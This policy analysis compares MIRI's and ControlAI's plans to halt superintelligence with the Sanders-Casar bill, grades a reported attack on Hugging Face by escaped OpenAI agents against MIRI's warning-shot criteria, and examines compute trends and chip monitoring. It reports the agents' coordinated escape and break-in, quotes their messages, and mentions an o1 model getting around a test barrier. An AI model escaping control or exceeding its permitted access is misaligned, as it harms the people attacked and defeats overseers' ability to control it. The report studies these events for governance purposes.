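The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposed the plan the day Sanders and Casar announced it. ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would delay medical breakthroughs and keep living costs higher for American families. Not everyone who worries about superintelligence supported the bill either. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a verifiable deal with China, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured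 approach".

### How the bill compares with the campaigns' plans

The bill combines a halt with licensing. The table compares it with MIRI's Agreement and the measures ControlAI proposes in *A Narrow Path* and in its briefs for legislators.

| | Sanders-Casar bill | The Agreement | ControlAI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries covered at first | United States | United States and China | Any country that adopts it |
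| New training run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the scale of DeepSeek-R1 | Below the pause threshold | Banned | No training licence needed |
| New training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Banned during the pause, then needs approval | Banned | Needs a licence |
| AI that builds better AI | Banned | Restricted, along with much human research | Banned |
| Duration | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause until the rules are ready | Until superintelligence can be built safely, perhaps decades | At least 20 years |

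The bill is closer to ControlAI's plan than to the Agreement. Both the bill and the plan set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, require licences above it and forbid AI from building AI. The shared threshold is only weak evidence that the sponsors borrowed from ControlAI, because the European Union's AI Act uses the same number. The pause initially makes the bill stricter than ControlAI's licences, and the part of the definition about destroying humanity resembles the Agreement.

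MIRI would probably object most to the pause binding only Americans, since Chinese companies could soon catch up. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to keep others from building superintelligence, but American companies would have to stop first. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

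Sanders cites nuclear arms control in reply. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan was "smart enough to understand" that he had to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, but the United States kept deploying its missiles in Europe until the Soviet Union agreed to destroy its equivalents too. The precedent supports an agreement like MIRI's more than it supports pausing first and negotiating later.

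Anton Leicht had warned that a popular movement might win a national moratorium and leave the treaty for later. Sanders and Casar at least wrote the international goal into their bill, but Congress could drop it during negotiations, and American law cannot make China sign a treaty.

### Whether MIRI or ControlAI helped with the bill

There is no sign that MIRI or ControlAI drafted the bill, briefed its sponsors on it or endorsed it. The sponsors' announcements of 3 and 23 September mention neither organisation. Sponsors usually advertise the organisations that support them, so MIRI and ControlAI probably had no formal part in the launch. The Associated Press names two supporters who work in the industry: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who said he was speaking for himself.

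They could still have had an informal influence, since the congressional staff ControlAI had met may have included Sanders's or Casar's. Sanders also hosted a briefing with experts for his colleagues in mid-September and attended a conference on AI legislation with Steve Bannon, but he had already announced the bill by then.

MIRI did help with a much milder bill, Representative Brad Sherman's proposal to fund research into detecting AI systems that develop goals of their own and preventing them from doing so. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Sherman's office, names Nate Soares as a consultant on the bill. The document was online by June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. It also says that the pause proposed in 2023 never happened, "nor is any future pause likely". Sherman therefore consulted Soares but did not expect the policy MIRI most wants.

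### The attack judged by MIRI's eight criteria

MIRI researchers have proposed eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot will occur and lead to effective action. They applied the criteria to AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but left cases of AI systems escaping on their own for later research. The grades below for the Hugging Face attack are therefore this report's own. This report uses MIRI's scale of pass, uncertain and fail to assess whether the attack was likely to produce limits as severe as the two campaigns want.

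| Criterion | What it requires | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event can plausibly happen | Pass |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to prevent the larger disaster | Uncertain |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Uncertain |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough for people to experience it as a single moment | Pass |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough for them to reconsider their beliefs | Pass |
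| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Pass |
| Produces backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Uncertain |
| Response available | A well-formed policy is ready, with well-placed advocates | Uncertain |

The attack happened, so it meets the first criterion. Whether it was timely depends on how soon someone could build superintelligence. If Coxon is right to fear extinction by the end of 2030, governments had time to pass national laws but perhaps not to put an international halt in place.

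The break-in at Hugging Face was not very visceral. MIRI's researchers compare the 2021 cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline, which led to fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States, with more sophisticated attacks that briefly cut off electricity in Ukraine. The fuel shortages made a much greater impression because they disrupted many people's daily lives. Most people had no reason to notice the break-in, but they could read what the agents had written to each other. Sanders quoted several of the messages, including "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

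The break-in took three days, and its details emerged over about six weeks. MIRI's researchers worry that people can get used to a series of gradually worsening events. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta could have had that effect, but members of Congress became more active afterwards.

Specialists had never seen hundreds of agents organise an attack together, though they had seen smaller incidents, such as OpenAI's o1 model getting around a barrier during a test in 2024. Even OpenAI took a week to trace the attack. Most legislators would have been more surprised than the specialists. The attack was also easy to attribute, because OpenAI accepted that its agents were responsible. After a pandemic, by contrast, investigators might never find out whether someone had used AI to design the virus.

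The backlash was mixed. MIRI's researchers expect people to respond to cyberattacks partly by demanding better AI for defence, which would speed up AI development. Sanders and Casar wanted to stop that development. But the Kill Switch and Stop Rogue AI acts would let companies keep building more powerful systems as long as they could monitor them and switch them off.

Legislators had something ready to introduce. MIRI's researchers warn that after a crisis governments often choose whatever is available and looks easy. They also ask whether governments have already tried those easier policies and found that they don't work. Congress had tried none of them. The Agreement was ready too, but nobody powerful in Congress was promoting it. The attack would meet this criterion for a law on audits or kill switches, but whether it would for an international halt is uncertain at best.

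The attack met four of the criteria and failed none outright, but anyone grading an event afterwards knows what happened next and may be too generous. MIRI's researchers also give no rule for combining the criteria, and a single weakness might be enough to prevent action. The backlash criterion is a particular problem because it partly measures the political response it is meant to predict. Federal law had not changed by early November, so the attack had not yet become a warning shot in the United States.

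### Three explanations for the change

The simplest explanation is that the attack frightened legislators. Gottheimer and Lawler cited it when they announced their bill, and the ten House members gave escaped agents as their reason for urgency. Sanders's first announcement described the attack at length. But these statements are weak evidence of motive, because politicians choose examples they expect to persuade others.

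Sanders was worried about AI long before July. In March he proposed a data centre moratorium that would last until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The announcement cited the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause, and remarks by Hassabis and Amodei about slowing down (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). By 11 May he had brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol and was asking Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to let scientists agree on "AI redlines" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*).

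The attack therefore cannot explain why Sanders wanted to slow AI down, though it might explain why he moved from a moratorium on data centres to a permanent ban on superintelligence. But he had other new reasons by September. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* quotes him citing a July warning from more than 1,000 scientists at the top AI companies that capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's control.

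Other members of Congress had also proposed AI bills before the attack. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9323* (2026) lists a bill dated 15 June that would create a federal department for AI and advanced technology. Hawley and Blumenthal both wrote to OpenAI about the attack, and nearly a year before it they had proposed a federal programme to evaluate powerful AI systems. Their bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders-Casar threshold.

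Warnings from insiders better explain how many members became involved in September. The Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times says bipartisan concern rose in the week of Coxon's warning. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Journal that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before and that it was "obviously a wake-up call". That may be true of most, but Hawley and Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Amodei and Yoshua Bengio in July 2023. Coxon's warning also cannot explain the Sanders-Casar bill, which its sponsors had announced several days earlier.

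Britain offers a rough comparison. ControlAI had 90 signatories there by 11 November 2025 (ControlAI, 2025), but the published total showed no clear rise between May and the end of July 2026, two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In mid-September, within days of Coxon's resignation, more than 70 parliamentarians asked for a ban. This suggests the attack alone brought in few new supporters. However, Parliament was on its summer break for much of the time between, and members could not back Alex Sobel's bill until it existed.

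An insider's warning probably carries weight because the person knows the technology and has something to lose by speaking. Two of Trump's allies, Cruz and White House adviser David Sacks, tried to undermine Coxon's credibility by sharing posts that questioned whether he had coordinated with non-profits that campaign on AI risk. Coxon said he had decided to leave on his own. If campaigners had helped him, his warning would be partly a success for persuasion. Even without coordination, he may have formed his views partly by reading people who had been making the argument for years.

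The campaigners' groundwork is the hardest influence to see. It includes Soares's help with Sherman's bill, ControlAI's congressional briefings, and the scientists' warnings that Sanders cited in March. Much of it came from people outside MIRI and ControlAI. Members of Congress could draw on public warnings and draft laws after the attack, but nearly everything they proposed was milder than the Agreement.

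Groundwork was probably the main reason the strictest bill had a sponsor. The attack seems to have hurried the July bills, and Coxon's resignation helped bring in many more members. These judgements are tentative because everything happened within about ten weeks. In that time OpenAI also released a much more powerful model, Trump was preparing for a summit with Xi, the midterm campaign was under way, and possible 2028 presidential candidates were rushing to publish AI plans. We can't know which of these people would have acted without the attack.

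### Trump's response and the midterms

On 14 September, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also wrote that strongly enforced regulation would drive AI companies into bankruptcy. Eight days later, according to Common Dreams, he said of AI at the UN General Assembly that his government would "encourage it, not rein it in". The next day, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and asked governments to agree on global safety rules.

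Trump also said in his speech that official documents would now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If people adopt the phrase, campaigners for a ban on superintelligence will have to explain that they don't mean all AI.

On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes it as a promise to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing in June, in Executive Order 14409, and the summer's incidents did not change his mind. At the start of November the United States still had no federal law imposing a halt or requiring licences for advanced AI.

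The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterms on 3 November. The next day Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill, said that a pause and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda. Sanders and Casar had asked for the same priority in September. One person who replied to Ansari said he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider, because AI research might save him.

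A Democratic majority should at least make hearings easier to arrange. Before the election, House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed something similar for the Senate. But earlier working groups produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps, and prominent Democrats attacked Sanders's data centre moratorium as soon as he announced it.

Voters did not clearly ask for limits on superintelligence either. Most voted against data centres in local ballots, but Tom's Hardware attributes the opposition to electricity bills, noise and other local effects as well as to AI itself. In a poll that the Associated Press reported in September, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Politicians could satisfy many of these voters by making companies pay for their own power and build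 somewhere else. Trump had already tried something like this with a pledge to protect household electricity customers, but it evidently did not satisfy most voters.

The new Congress could probably pass a modest AI law more easily than a ban. Trump has said he favours kill switches, and Republicans have helped write several of the bills on shutdowns and audits. A ban would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Without either, a ban could not become law until the next president takes office in January 2029, which would leave about two years on Coxon's timetable.

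## What each plan does if no incident arrives

MIRI and ControlAI could end up without a warning shot in two ways. AI might cause no alarming incident before somebody builds superintelligence, or its incidents might be too mild or too familiar to force governments to act. By early November 2026, the summer's escapes looked like the second case, at least in the United States, where they had led to several bills but no new federal law.

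If no incident arrives, MIRI can offer governments smaller steps that would make a later halt easier, and ControlAI can take its argument to more legislators in more countries. But neither plan can succeed without eventually persuading powerful governments that the danger justifies large sacrifices.

### MIRI's smaller steps

Scher and colleagues list measures governments could start immediately. The United States could track AI chips, investigate smuggling routes and pay for trials that use satellite data to check on data centres. It could fund research into chips that report their location and the kind of work they are doing. It could recruit people to monitor AI, put one White House body in charge of AI strategy, and plan its response to an AI emergency. With China, it could set up hotlines and agree on how to test whether openly released models would help someone make a biological weapon.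 Both governments could avoid building secret data centres.

These steps need little political will because no company would have to stop developing AI, and some of them appeal to people who oppose a halt. For example, an official who wants to beat China in AI also wants to know where smuggled chips go. Another step is information sharing between AI companies and the government, which Donald Trump's June order on voluntary early access to powerful models already resembles.

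Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat this kind of work as building the capability for a coordinated halt. They think this capability could support several plans for governing AI, so governments could begin building it without agreeing that a halt will be necessary. Malo Bourgon of MIRI made a similar case at the Canadian hearings where Krueger also testified. He said the political will for strict limits does not exist, but that countries should build the technical, legal and institutional means to impose them in case it appears.

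An off-switch, meaning the ability to halt AI development, is the closest thing MIRI has to a fallback. If leaders become convinced late, a government with trained inspectors and a register of chips could act much faster than one starting from nothing. But the off-switch would not halt development until it was used, and MIRI itself concludes that humanity would probably have to use it and keep frontier development halted for a long time.

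### From promises to limits

Scher and colleagues also sketch six stages by which the United States and China might reach the full Agreement and, eventually, safe superintelligence.

| Stage | What governments would do | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promise not to use AI for certain purposes, track chips, start research on verification | Very little |
| 2 | Open secure channels, exchange confidential reports every year, give notice of large training runs | Some secrecy |
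| 3 | Negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways to verify them | More secrecy, and some freedom to race |
| 4 | Put the Agreement into force | More capable general-purpose AI |
| 5 | Work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentration of power | The same, possibly for decades |
| 6 | Build superintelligence safely | Sole control over it |

The first stage is clearly possible without an incident. In 2024, without an AI disaster to prompt them, the United States and China agreed that people, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But they gave up almost nothing, since neither had much reason to hand those decisions to AI.

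The second stage is more demanding. The yearly reports would describe what the most important systems can do, what hardware they use and where the data centres are, but would leave out model weights and algorithms. The largest data centres are already visible by satellite, so governments would lose less secrecy than it might appear. The two countries have begun to move in this direction. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. But the announcement came after the summer's escapes, so it doesn't show what the two countries would have done if the escapes hadn't happened.

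The plan becomes difficult at the third stage, because governments would have to negotiate limits on their own companies. Scher and colleagues say governments could take more substantial steps as political will increases, and believe leaders would find that will if they and the public understood how extreme the risks are. They present the stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. MIRI says a crisis, popular support or better-informed policymakers might prompt rapid action. Without a crisis, only the last two remain, and MIRI's book and interviews were already meant to produce them.

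The early stages might help a little. Reports exchanged in stage two could alarm leaders about what the other country's systems can do, and successful inspection trials would weaken the objection that nobody could verify a halt. But the early stages could also make leaders complacent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. After a mild AI incident, a president could open a hotline, believe it had solved the problem, and never reach stage three.

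### ControlAI's route through national laws

ControlAI expects informed legislators and a worried public to win national bans on superintelligence. The countries with bans would then form a coalition that takes superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war, and use inspections and sanctions to stop others from building it. None of this requires an incident, so if none comes, ControlAI would continue the same work, preferably with a much larger staff.

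Miotti and colleagues would spend part of a $50 million budget on about 18 staff to brief Congress. They believe this team could meet every member within three to six months. ControlAI had recently met 18 members in five months with roughly one employee, and at that rate 18 employees would need about eight months. The estimate is optimistic but not absurd, provided the remaining members are as willing to meet as the first 18 were.

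Miotti and colleagues say the budget would also pay to show every American adult their advertisements at least three times, but they think people need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it. They could instead reach a tenth of adults about 30 times each. They also hope to recruit 2 million supporters within a year. About 2% of the people on ControlAI's mailing list currently act when asked to contact a lawmaker. At that rate, 40,000 of the 2 million would respond to each appeal.

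ControlAI measures its progress partly by counting public statements by lawmakers it has briefed, and by April 2026 it had counted 21 in Britain. A statement counts only if it mentions extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence. This rule is sensible while incidents are mild, because ControlAI could otherwise mistake a burst of speeches about hacking for support for a ban. ControlAI can still back smaller measures, as it did with the British shutdown power, but these supplement its plan and would not achieve its aim.

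Miotti and colleagues' 10% estimate depends on six conditions. Besides the public attention and the international ban already described, ControlAI would have to keep a good internal culture while growing very quickly, get the results it expects from its spending, and keep raising money if the campaign lasts more than a year. Public debate would have to stay focused enough to produce an effective ban. If the six conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a 68% chance of holding to give 10% overall. That seems high for making superintelligence one of the ten most salient issues in the United States and two or three other major countries. But the conditions are probably linked, since a campaign that attracts that much attention would raise money more easily.

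ControlAI expects to need less money than other political campaigns because almost nobody wants to die. American abortion campaigns cost roughly $400 million in 2024, with each side spending to defeat the other. A reader of ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected by citing "mistake vs conflict theory", which distinguishes disputes caused by misunderstanding from those caused by opposed interests. ControlAI's plan works best for misunderstandings. An executive or president who knows the risk and still expects to gain from AI will not change course after another briefing, so ControlAI would have to defeat that person politically.

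### Whether other countries could press the United States and China

If Washington and Beijing refuse to act, ControlAI's fallback is an agreement it has designed for middle powers, countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan that have large economies but little prospect of building the most advanced AI. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries outside the agreement. If an outsider pursued dangerous AI research, members would impose joint sanctions and increase them, if necessary, to complete economic isolation. As membership grew, one superpower might join to put pressure on the other.

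The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Without the United States, the G7 countries, which ControlAI prioritizes, would meet neither condition, since the other six produce about 18% of world output at market exchange rates and have about 5% of the population. Adding the rest of the European Union would satisfy the economic condition and raise the population share to about 8%. India alone could make up the difference. Without India, ControlAI would have to win over several large developing countries, where it has barely started. Miotti and colleagues say that another $5 million a year would let them keep at least one person in almost every G20 country.

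The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea also have more power over AI than their populations suggest, because the world depends on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China is trying to replace each of these suppliers, but in November 2025 MIRI described its progress as slow. If the three countries stopped these exports together, the United States and China would both struggle to obtain new advanced chips.

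This leverage would be hard to use. American and Chinese companies could keep training AI on the chips they already own. American firms design most AI chips and make parts of the Dutch machines, so the United States could retaliate against its suppliers. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military protection, so their leaders would use this leverage only if they feared superintelligence more than losing that protection.

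MIRI's plan avoids this problem of leverage by treating the United States and China as necessary members. The first countries to join would face the highest monitoring costs, since they would have the most outsiders to watch and the fewest partners to help. MIRI expects the two superpowers to pay for much of the monitoring and to attract smaller countries by offering access to their computing power. Middle powers acting alone would have to pay for it themselves while facing retaliation from both. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that even bitter enemies sometimes unite against an immediate threat, and that the United States and China should do the same. Without an incident, however, the two rivals may not consider the threat immediate.

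Middle powers also have easier choices. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, describes one in which a country commits to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers could preserve their influence by building factories and semiconductor plants and, if they already have nuclear weapons, by keeping the ability to retaliate. They could then demand that a future American superintelligence refuse to crush them. Neither option prevents superintelligence, but both are easier to accept for a government that is unsure about extinction.

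ControlAI acknowledges that sanctions may fail once a superpower thinks superintelligence is close. In extreme cases its agreement would let members treat dangerous AI research like an armed attack and defend themselves. It is hard to imagine Canada or Germany doing this to the United States. A coalition of middle powers probably could not force both superpowers to stop, but it could still propose negotiations, pay for verification research and make the subject harder for them to ignore.

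### How long persuasion might take in Britain

About 46 MPs signed ControlAI's statement in its first 16 months, or just under three a month. A majority of the House of Commons is 326, so at that rate ControlAI would need another eight years, until mid-2034, to sign up the remaining 280. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, so some signatories would lose their seats along the way.

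Support may not grow at a constant rate. Early supporters can recruit their colleagues, as some of ControlAI's did. Party leaders can also shift support quickly. Labour won 411 seats in 2024, and if a Labour prime minister adopted a ban, most of the party's MPs would probably vote for it whether or not ControlAI had briefed them. Support could also stall well below a majority if the most sympathetic MPs have already signed, and ControlAI's slower progress since December 2025 makes this a serious possibility.

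An MP who signed could still oppose a particular bill because of its cost, its wording or instructions from party leaders. But a bill can pass with fewer than 326 votes when some MPs are absent. The eight-year figure is therefore more useful as a check on the campaign's speed than as a forecast. If superintelligence is only a few years away, ControlAI probably cannot win in time by collecting signatures at its old rate, and would need a faster campaign or a government that takes up the cause.

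### What delay does to the limits

While campaigners gather support, researchers find ways to train equally capable AI with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a developer using 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now could build a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. A newer estimate puts the annual fall at about sixfold, in which case the developer's model would match one that takes 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

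| Delay | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run, if needs fall threefold a year | If needs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 8 years | 6.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10³⁰ |

The eight-year row assumes that ControlAI's pace in Britain and the technical trend both continue. Neither can be relied on for that long, but even the three-year figures are a problem. After three years, a run at the Agreement's upper limit would match a run today of well over 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which ControlAI and the Sanders-Casar bill would require permission.

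Governments could lower the training limit to compensate. After three years, they would have to reduce it from 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP on the slower trend, and to 4.6 × 10²¹ on the faster one. The Agreement would let developers train small enough models without telling anyone, and the second figure is less than half the threshold for those models. The limit on unmonitored hardware would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to less than one. On the faster trend, a typical home computer would exceed it.

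Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if such trends continued, and doubt that anyone could monitor them. The Agreement's research restrictions might slow these trends once in effect, but people would still know the methods discovered during the delay.

Progress may also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' ordinary progress. A MIRI analysis from December 2025 suggests that the computation later developers need to match an existing capability might fall 60-fold each year. If so, one year's delay would do more damage than three years' delay on the threefold trend.

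These calculations treat every improvement as equally effective on small and large models, which may exaggerate what a small developer could do. They also leave out gains from letting a model do more computation when it answers a question, which a limit on training does not directly control. Scher and colleagues think the Agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but might not be if they waited.

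### Finding the chips later

The longer an agreement is delayed, the more chips inspectors will have to find and the more useful each hidden chip will be. Under the Agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, monitoring would start on the first day for clusters of more than 10,000 H100s, by the tenth day for those above 1,000 and by the hundredth for those above 100. Inspectors would account for most of the world's computing power quickly, because most chips are in a few large data centres. Finding the smallest clusters could take until the second year, even though the formal deadline is 120 days.

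The remainder could still be enough for a secret project. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A cluster of 1,000 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. After three more years on the slower trend, those 1,000 chips could do in those 12 days what would take 27,000 chips today. Intelligence services can probably find a cluster of 27,000, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find one of 1,000.

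Governments could reduce this problem by tracking chips before they agree to anything else. Scher and colleagues want governments to monitor clusters above 1,000 H100s before the Agreement begins, and to prepare secure buildings for chips that owners would have to move. Investigators would rely heavily on manufacturers' recent sales records, so starting before owners have resold the chips several times would help. This is the best practical reason to take MIRI's immediate steps even if nobody expects a halt soon.

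### How much time forecasters expect

Whether either campaign can succeed at an ordinary political pace depends on when superintelligence might arrive. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They think such systems might then produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years.

Some people at AI companies expect this sooner. Jack Clark estimated about a 30% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human help by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032.

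The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and its median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, expected it in 2047. These dates assume that it arrives this century, and the institute's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

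If Clark's dates are right, the United States and China might complete the first two stages of MIRI's path, but they would have little time to negotiate and verify a halt. At its steady pace in Britain, ControlAI would win a Commons majority several years too late. If the institute's dates are right, both campaigns would have time to recover from lost votes, changes of government and failed negotiations.

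Rapid improvements in algorithms would bring superintelligence closer and weaken limits on computation. If superintelligence takes until 2050 because those improvements slow down, the limits would also last longer. But if it takes that long for some other reason while training keeps needing less computation, governments could have decades to negotiate and still find that a halt based on counting chips no longer works.
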